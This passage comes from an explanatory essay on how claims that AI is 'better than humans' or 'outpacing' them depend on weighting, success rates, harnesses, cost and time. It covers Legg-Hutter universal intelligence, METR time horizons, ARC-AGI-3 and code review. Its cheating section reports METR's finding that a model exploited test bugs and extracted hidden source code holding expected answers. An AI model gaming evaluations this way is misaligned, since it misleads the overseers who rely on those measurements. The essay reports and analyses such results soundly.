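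The paper also warns that the total can mislead. A system with no long-term memory storage could score 90% despite having a kind of amnesia. Chojecki describes the paper's approach as "non-compensatory in spirit", meaning that strengths can't hide a severe weakness, but in a simple sum they can. The paper compares a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which arguably supports a geometric mean better than a sum. It recommends publishing the scores for each ability along with the total. That seems right to me as a minimum, but readers also need to know what the weakness prevents the system from doing.

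Another objection concerns tests designed for people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, yet nobody should conclude that they have reached human-level general intelligence. Doing well on such puzzles may go along with a wider set of abilities in people but may not in machines, so each ability a machine is said to have needs its own evidence.

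### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Developers test different models on different benchmarks, so a plain average would favour models tested on easier ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids this by estimating the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together when it combines results. Examiners use similar methods to compare pupils who sat different papers.

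Ho and colleagues published the method, known as benchmark stitching, in 2025. It gives each model one ability number, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which is how sharply scores on it rise with ability. The predicted score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Nobody sets the weights by hand, but if most of the available benchmarks test mathematics and coding, the index will mostly reflect those skills.

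Genewein and colleagues call benchmark stitching "a sound framework" for extrapolating AI capabilities. One reason to think a single number can work is that models' abilities tend to rise together. *A Definition of AGI* cites two studies from 2024 that found these abilities highly correlated with the computing power used in training. But this is a pattern among AI models. Humans have a different mix of strengths, so a number that ranks models well might still compare a model with a person poorly.

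A ranking can be good even if the gaps between the scores aren't meaningful. The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, multiplied by α, so Epoch can choose any zero point and unit size. A model with twice the index score of another is therefore not twice as capable, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

The sizes of the gaps are also partly a matter of convention. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model's predicted score goes from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95% as its ability goes from the benchmark's difficulty to one, two and three units above it. These equal steps in ability raise the score by 23, 15 and 7 points. Replacing each ability number C with e^C, and adjusting the formula to match, leaves every prediction and ranking the same, but each step in ability is then nearly three times the one before. The same test results could therefore appear as a straight line or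 as explosive growth, so claims about how fast the index is rising depend partly on the choice of scale. A gap is meaningful only if someone connects it to something outside the index, such as the share of a job that the better model can do.

### Weighting every computable task

The most ambitious average covers every computable task. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned this into a formula:

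Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, which could be a program or a person. It takes in everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can't exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
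- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a chosen "reference machine", which works somewhat like a choice of programming language.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π) is the agent's overall score.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but 58 would be a wrong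 answer on an intelligence test.

The chess computer Deep Blue plays chess superbly but gets a very low score under this measure, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue does badly at nearly everything else. A simple program that learns by trial and error in many environments would score higher, which fits the idea that intelligence is general. However, nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment.

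*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula. A task can have a short description without being important to anyone.

The choice of reference machine causes a deeper problem. Legg and Hutter point out that switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which they say is small for reasonable machines. But each extra bit halves a task's weight, so a 100-bit difference could change the weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that the choice of machine can reverse the ranking.

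Their proof uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. They construct an environment that gives no further reward if an agent starts with the same action as AIXI, and full reward forever if it starts with any other. They then choose a different reference machine that gives this one environment, say, 99% of the total weight. The same AIXI agent now scores at most 1%, while any agent that starts with another action scores at least 99%. They also show that every computable agent, even one that does nothing, gets close to the top score on some reference machine.

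Nobody would choose such a machine in practice, and Leike and Hutter call some of the machines in their proofs "unnatural". The result doesn't show that sensible choices would produce such large disagreements. But Leike and Hutter knew of no satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. Requiring that a machine be easy to translate into a standard one leaves open which standard to use. So the mathematics doesn't remove the need to choose weights.

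Another of their theorems shows that no agent can do at least as well as another on every computable task and better on some. Suppose an AI and a person would act differently at some point. Then there is a computable task that leads up to that point, rewards whoever does what the person would do, and gives nothing to anyone else. So no AI, however capable, could beat humans at every computable task. The tasks that prevent it are absurd, so the theorem is no reason to worry less about AI, but a claim about "all tasks" has to restrict the tasks somehow.

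Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, say that they don't use the score literally. They suggest that anyone who finds the set too broad could limit it to tasks of present and future human interest. That would remove the absurd tasks, but somebody would still have to decide what humans are interested in and how much weight to give each interest.

### At least human at everything

If the rule is that an AI must match humans on every skill, it passes only when its weakest skill reaches human level. *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (Grace, 2015) argued that "human-level" is then a misleading name, because many of the AI's other skills will be far above that level by then. A "human-level" AI built in 2015 would have been far better than people at arithmetic.

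For example, suppose humans score 100 on each of three skills and an AI scores 40, 120 and 300. If all three of the AI's scores grow by the same proportion, the weakest will reach 100 when the others reach 300 and 750. Calling the AI "human-level" at that point would be misleading, because it would score 3 and 7.5 times as high as humans on the other two skills.

The point depends on how uneven the AI's skills are when the last one reaches human level. If developers worked only on the weakest skill, the gaps would be smaller. In the example, though, the AI would still have three times the human score on its best skill. GPT-5's profile, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, suggests that large gaps are realistic. Genewein and colleagues also expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks, although their definition requires only median performance on most of them.

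AI Impacts keeps the stricter meaning of "human-level" because the looser one, "competitive with a human", would let a machine's strengths offset its weaknesses. By that looser standard, a microscope is superhuman if a company would pay more for it than for a worker. But AI Impacts warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any system technically qualifies. For example, an AI that can't remember last week might still automate a great deal of office work or break into a bank.

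### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), also published on his blog as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept" because intelligence is not a single dimension. Minds combine many kinds of thinking, including deduction, spatial reasoning and several sorts of memory. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which a person couldn't, but that doesn't make the squirrel smarter.

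Kelly also argued from engineering that designers can't make a machine best at everything, because improving one feature means giving up another. He predicted that AI systems would exceed people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He noted that after 200 years of industry, still no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) parodies this kind of argument by claiming to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. It is dated 1 April 2017, more than three weeks before Kelly's essay came out, so it wasn't a reply to him. One of its seven arguments is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, because it might refer to height, weight, volume or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". Since there are infinitely many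 measures, the argument goes, any machine will be larger than humans on some and smaller on others. The paper concedes in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed humans "in narrow dimensions".

The parody successfully rebuts the claim that comparing AI and human intelligence is meaningless. Size has several dimensions, but a cargo ship is longer, taller, wider and heavier than a person, so it is larger by any measure anyone would use. Similarly, an AI that beat humans at every kind of thinking would be smarter than humans, and nobody would need to weigh one kind against another. Kelly's own prediction that "no one entity will do all we do better" could be true or false only if doing it all better means something.

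But the parody doesn't show that any AI will be like a cargo ship. A lamp post is taller than a person but thinner, so whether it is larger depends on the measure. An AI with GPT-5's profile is more like the lamp post, and Kelly is right that calling it smarter or less smart than a human hides a choice about how to weight different abilities.

Kelly's argument from engineering is weaker. A general system only has to beat humans, who also face trade-offs, and not every specialised machine. It can also use specialised tools, as a person uses a calculator, or consist of many specialised parts. Kelly accepts that machines "as a class" can beat the physical achievements of an individual human. The equivalent claim about thinking is much easier to satisfy if "AI" means all AI systems together than if it means a single system.

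Chilson and Schwitzgebel defend a more careful version of Kelly's view. They argue that every way of reducing intelligence to one number involves arbitrary choices, but they don't call comparisons meaningless. One formula may give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another that is about as plausible gives a very different result. They expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside failures that few people would make. But they accept that chess machines are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric", so some comparisons depend very little on which reasonable measure people choose.

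People can check whether the arbitrariness matters in a given case by varying the weights. In the earlier example, the AI scored 40 at managing a project and lost its lead once project management counted for more than 36% of the total. If it had scored 79 against the humans' 80, it would still have failed a test that required it to win on every task. But it would have led on the weighted average unless project management counted for about 96% of the total, and a critic would have to explain why mathematics and coding together should count for so little.

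## Setting the time, cost, reliability and equipment of the comparison

Even when everyone agrees on which humans and tasks to use, whether a system is "better than humans" depends on how often it has to succeed, how the testers score cheating, what software surrounds the model, and how much time and money each side may use. News reports of AI results often give the score and leave out most of these conditions.

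### Reliability and the time horizon

A system that succeeds half the time can be very useful for hunting bugs, since a failed attempt costs little, but nobody would let it run a payroll. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI, publishes the best-known measure that states the success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the researchers calculate it:

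1. They pay professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded.
2. They run an AI agent on each task six times.
3. They fit an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. They find the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80%.

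With a logarithm, each doubling of length counts as an equal step in difficulty, so going from one hour to two is the same as going from four to eight. The curve has the same shape as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time a human needs, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, h is the 50% horizon, and the slope b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

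On METR's original set of 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. METR (2026) repeated the 50% figure when it released a larger set. The slope, b, follows from these two horizons. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The drop from 289 minutes to 27 is 3.42 halvings, so b is 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.405. This means that each time the task length halves, the odds of success rise by about 50%.

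The same slope gives a horizon for any success rate. A 95% success rate means odds of 19 to 1, which takes 7.26 halvings of the 289 minutes, so the 95% horizon is just under 2 minutes.

| Success rate | Odds | Task length | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 h 49 min | METR |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 27 min | METR |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | about 2 min | arithmetic on the assumed curve |
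| 99% | 99 to 1 | about 7 seconds | arithmetic on the assumed curve |

So the same model could be suitable for five-hour tasks or only for two-minute tasks, depending on how much failure its user can accept. But the last two rows are calculated, not measured, and they can change a lot when the data or fitting changes. METR later changed its tasks and corrected a mistake in its fitting. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, now puts Opus 4.5's horizons at about 4.9 hours at 50% and 49 minutes at 80%. The 50% figure has hardly changed, but the same arithmetic now gives 6 to 7 minutes at 95%, more than three times as long as before.

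The assumption that each doubling of task length is an equal step in difficulty may also be wrong in the range that matters here. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. If so, Opus 4.5 might not be much more reliable on a two-minute task than on a half-hour one. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

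The 50% success rate in a 50% horizon is also an average over tasks of that length, and the agent's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the tasks that had mixed results, so a user is much better off knowing which tasks the model can do than knowing only the average.

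METR times only the people who finish a task, so its time horizons reflect how long successful people take, not how often people fail. An agent that succeeds at half of all five-hour tasks could be better or worse than the professionals, depending on how many of them gave up. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimates that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's human times were consistently too long or too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

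### The longest horizons

Metavert lists these horizons from METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026:

| Model | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

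Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's time horizon at 50% success but a shorter one at 80%. The margins of error overlap, so the order could be due to chance. Still, someone choosing between them for unsupervised work would want the 80% figures.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This applies to the 50% figure for Mythos Preview, which has a margin of error from 8.5 to 55 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that a test can find a model's limit only if it includes enough tasks that the model fails. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR had also measured human times for just 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and the rest are estimates.

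In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the new tasks, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Longer tasks can raise the upper limit of what METR can measure. But work that a computer can't mark needs human judges, and METR will have to report how much those judges agree.

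Results from inside companies are lower. *Research acceleration*, from OpenAI, estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates by kind of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that the 80% horizon on real work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own allowance for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

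Naam concludes that METR's chart is badly misleading about what AI can do. This is a fair criticism of how people use the chart, because a 12-hour horizon doesn't measure how much of a company's work an agent can take over. But it goes too far as a criticism of METR, which says that its tasks are tidier than real jobs and that its human times are those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. An expert who does know it might finish a "two-hour" task in far less time.

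### Whether cheating counts

The time horizon also depends on what the testers count as success. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task rules out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

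| How METR treated cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most useful for estimating the model's limit. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

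Counting cheating as failure seems the best rule for testing a claim that a model can do the work. A freelancer who copies the answer from a hidden file hasn't shown that they can write the program, so a client with a different problem couldn't rely on them. The rule may understate ability, because a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Cheating is also evidence for claims about danger, since getting around a test's restrictions is a skill that matters for security. It should be scored separately, because the task was meant to measure a different skill.

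GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case of a wider problem with cheating. According to Metavert, METR found in May 2026 that reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. If a report doesn't mention cheating, the testers may not have looked for it.

### A harness that remembers

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score measures how few actions a player needs compared with a human baseline, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the player solved 60% of the games.

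ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. "Reasoning effort" is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
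|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| high | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| none | 35.2%, for $49,791 | 96.7%, for $23,457 |

The harness affected Astra's performance more than the reasoning effort did. Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI had argued for this change before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC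 Prize's own tests of Astra showed the same effect.

The case for the Provider Adapter as the fair comparison with humans is that the testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. A person who had only a list of past moves and some short notes would surely do worse. The adapter is also closer to how people use the model in OpenAI's products.

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it puts every company's model behind the same interface, and because ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Another argument for it is that the human testers had no scratch pad, so a model that can write itself notes already has equipment they lacked.

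The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because losing every unspoken thought is a much bigger handicap than lacking a notepad. The Standard harness is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models. A score from one harness isn't comparable with a score from the other. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still eight times Sol's score.

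Giving the model more tools would change the comparison again. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run its own code, and for one maze game it wrote programs to find routes and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize says such results show what the model and its tools can do together. A comparable human would be a programmer with a laptop, but the human testers were members of the public without laptops.

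Harnesses don't always matter this much. When METR moved its tests from one software framework to another, o3's horizon on the original tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. On the larger set of tasks, the three models METR ran in both frameworks scored almost the same in each. The size of the effect has to be measured, because knowing the model and benchmark isn't enough to predict it.

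### Hours and dollars

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR, 2024) showed that whether AI agents outperform human experts can depend on how much time they are given. It set both the same problems in machine-learning research. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR designed the problems so that most experts could make progress in eight hours. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the humans. With eight hours, the humans narrowly outscored the agents. When each side had 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the humans scored twice as high as the agents.

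All three results came from the same study, in which humans gained more than AI from extra time. A journalist could have used it to report either that AI had overtaken researchers or that it was far behind them. The two-hour limit was the relevant one for a claim about quick help with an experiment, but a claim about replacing researchers had to be based on the longest limit available.

Those agents are long out of date. METR has since added RE-Bench problems to the tasks it uses to measure time horizons, and several models now have 50% horizons well past two hours, with some past eight. Humans probably now need a much longer time limit to overtake agents, if they still can. Time horizons can't settle this, because they are based on how often an agent reaches a fixed standard, while RE-Bench compared the quality of human and agent work when time ran out.

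Cost can likewise change the verdict. A preview of o3 scored up to 88% on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024, but ARC Prize later estimated that it cost about $4,500 per puzzle, when a person would have solved one for about $5. The result showed that AI could solve the puzzles, but not that it could do so at a competitive price. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, almost 400 times cheaper. Claims that AI is too expensive to compete therefore need a date, just as claims that it is too weak do.

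It isn't always clear what to count as the human's cost. ARC Prize paid its ARC-AGI-3 testers $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. That is at most about $18 a game. Astra's best run cost $18,817. To match the human price, the run would have had to cover more than 1,000 games, and the benchmark has far fewer. By this measure, Astra was more efficient than people in actions but much less efficient in money. But ARC Prize points out that most of the fee pays for a person's time and willingness to come. If the human's cost is only the electricity that would power a brain, it is less than a tenth of a cent per game. The wage is more useful to an employer, and the energy figure to a scientist comparing two ways of thinking.

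The price of one task can also be a poor guide to total spending. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, and the heaviest tenth each used at least $23,000. List prices are what customers pay, not what the computing costs OpenAI, but an outside firm paying them for this much use would spend more on the agents than on most employees. The output comes from a researcher with a large computing budget, so the fair comparison is with a researcher who can spend the same sum on something else, such as assistants.

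### What to ask for before accepting "better than humans"

Besides the humans and the tasks, a reader should expect a report to state at least the following:

- How often each side succeeded on the same tasks, with margins of error. A time horizon alone doesn't give the human success rate.
- How long each side had, how many attempts it got and what they cost.
- What each side could use, including notes, code, the internet and other AI systems. For the model, this means naming the harness and saying what it remembers.
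- Whether the testers looked for cheating, how they scored it and how much the result would change under another rule.
- Whether the system failed enough tasks for the test to find its limit.

A claim about Astra that comes close to this standard would be fairly long. Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels when it ran at maximum effort, at a cost of $17,332, in a harness that kept its reasoning between moves. The humans were members of the public without notepads, and the median excludes anyone who didn't finish the level.

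## Telling a lead apart from faster work and faster improvement

A comparison like the one between Astra and the ARC-AGI-3 players shows who did better on a particular date. People who say AI will "outpace" humans often mean something else. They use the word for at least four claims, and each needs its own measurement.

| Claim | What to measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI does better | quality or success rate on the same tasks | an AI changes more minds than champion debaters do |
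| AI works faster | time taken to reach the same result | an AI writes in minutes a program that takes a person a day |
| AI improves faster | change in ability per year | a model gains 15 points on a test while people gain 5 |
| AI outruns society | AI's output or progress against people's capacity to review, regulate or adapt | programmers produce code faster than colleagues can read it |

An AI system can be ahead of humans, work faster than they do, or improve faster than they do, and any one of these can be true without the others. A child may improve at chess faster than a grandmaster and still lose every game they play. Software can produce job applications fast enough to overwhelm a recruiter, even if each one is worse than what a person would have written.

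### Improving faster while still behind

Suppose an AI scores 40 on a test and gains 15 points a year, while humans start at 100 and gain 5. The AI improves three times as fast, but it starts 60 points behind and closes the gap by only 10 points a year, so it doesn't catch up until year six, when both score 130. In year three, when humans lead by 115 to 85, a journalist could truthfully write that AI was outpacing humans, meaning that it was improving faster, or that humans were well ahead.

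The date also depends on both rates staying the same. If the AI gained 7 points a year instead of 15, it would need 30 years to catch up, even though it would still be improving faster than humans.

Which side is improving faster can depend on whether improvement is measured in points or percentages. Suppose an AI's score rises from 10 to 20 in a year while the human score rises from 100 to 120. The AI has improved by 100% and the humans by 20%, but the AI has gained only 10 points to their 20. If these yearly point gains continue, the AI will fall further behind. If the percentage gains continue instead, the AI will lead by 320 to 249 five years after the first measurement. The same scores can therefore support opposite forecasts, so anyone who says "improving faster" has to specify whether they mean points or percentages.

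### Rates and their scales

Percentages and doubling times make sense only if zero on the scale means none of the thing measured. METR's time horizon meets this condition because it is a length of working time, but the Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't because its zero is arbitrary. Growth in the time horizon is therefore better reported as a doubling time, and growth in the index in points a year.

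Even a doubling time depends on the success rate used. Between Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the 50% horizon in Metavert's list grew at a rate that would double it about every two months, while the 80% horizon grew at a rate that would double it every five or six months.

The margins of error matter as much. The margin for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026, is so wide that the doubling time since Opus 4.5 could be anywhere from about six weeks to about six months. Two models are too few to forecast from, and a trend fitted through many would be steadier, but a quoted doubling time should still come with its success rate, period and margin of error.

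*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) places Claude Opus 4.8 at 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Epoch index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 and the paper appeared in September 2026, so Anthropic's models gained at least 10 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the index rises by about 15 points when the computing power used in training grows tenfold. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms, and round down from 11.25. Combining the two estimates gives a higher figure of roughly 15 points a year, if an algorithm that needs half the computing power raises the index as much as doubling the computing power does.

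The same progress looks much larger on the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use in their equations, which is e raised to the power of the index. A 15-point gain in the index is more than a three-million-fold increase on that scale.

Researchers also disagree about the rates themselves. Algorithmic efficiency, for example, is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues list most of these estimates, and Genewein and colleagues give the sixfold one:

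| What the researchers estimated | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 20 months |
| Pretraining, the largest models | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3 times | 8 months |
| The whole training process | 3.5 times | 7 months |
| Modern models, across many benchmarks | 6 times | 5 months |
| The whole training process, a 2026 estimate | 10 times | 4 months |

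Pretraining is the first stage of training, usually on a huge body of text. The estimates disagree partly because they measure different stages, but the two estimates for the whole process still differ by almost a factor of three.

### When output grows faster than review

The claim that AI outruns society compares AI with what people can check or absorb, and software companies have the best data on this. Developers submit changes to a program as "pull requests", which colleagues normally review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of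 reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. Humans reviewed about 211 of those, up from 89, but the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to 99. "AI outpaced human review" is a fair description of this company, as long as readers don't take it to mean that people reviewed less.

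He and colleagues found little sign that the software got worse, which would be a further claim. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures could miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company gave its staff AI tools without spending limits, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what a typical firm would see. Their main estimate is that AI use itself raised a developer's output by about 46%, much less than the overall doubling.

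*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Humans reviewed about 80% of those with no detectable AI use, and the share for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. But this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the share reviewed by humans fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The researchers couldn't yet detect any AI use in early 2024, so AI can't explain all of the low rate of human review.

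Writing code faster also doesn't increase software releases by the same amount. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Across three generations of tools, ending with autonomous agents, AI increased coding activity by a cumulative 180%. But according to MIT Sloan, the developers started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) gives a larger gap, with 741% more code written and 20% more releases.

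Bottlenecks can explain why a large gain at one stage becomes a small one overall. If writing code made up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI made that part 2.8 times as fast while the rest took as long as before, developers could make 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues found that human effort elsewhere in the process limits the gains, and that four app marketplaces had moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. So AI can greatly outpace people at writing code while speeding up the supply of useful software much less.

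Governments have a similar problem with laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares AI and political institutions to the hobbits and Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*. Treebeard, a tree-like creature, needs a day to say hello, so he can hardly act in time to save his forest. We can test the analogy once we have figures for both speeds. If a law takes two years to pass and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the law will first apply to systems built with about 100 times the effective compute of those its drafters had in mind. That gap matters a lot for a law that lists specific tests, and less for one that makes companies liable for harm.

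### "Pace" as something to control

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warn that AI development may accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", which is a claim about AI outrunning people's capacity to oversee it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", where "pace" means to control the speed.

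They don't ask anyone to slow down now or say what speed would be too fast. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". The vagueness allowed people with different aims to sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI wants a plan for slowing development in case that becomes necessary, while his colleague Leo Gao thinks people must coordinate a slowdown to survive. thezvi, who supports the letter, considers the ambiguity deliberate and justified. The ambiguity probably attracted more signatures, but it also means that nobody can cite all 1,224 signatories as supporters of a slowdown.

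Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, goes further and says that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He compares progress in capabilities with progress in safety, not with human ability. He adds that progress "will still seem fast". According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he isn't calling for a halt, and he thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk.

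We can convert an extra year or two into a rate of improvement once we specify the critical level. If that level is 30 points above today's best model on the Epoch index and models gain 15 points a year, they would reach it in two years. Delaying that by one year would require slowing to 10 points a year, and delaying it by two would require slowing to 7.5. The extra time would be useful only if safety research kept its pace, so a slowdown that also deprived safety researchers of money or computing power would achieve less.

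### Whether AI could pull ahead by improving itself

The best-known reason to expect AI to outpace humans is that it might speed up its own improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's version of this argument in 2010, in three steps:

1. People will build AI that is at least as intelligent as humans.
2. If they do, AI more intelligent than any human will follow.
3. If that happens, AI far more intelligent than any human will follow.

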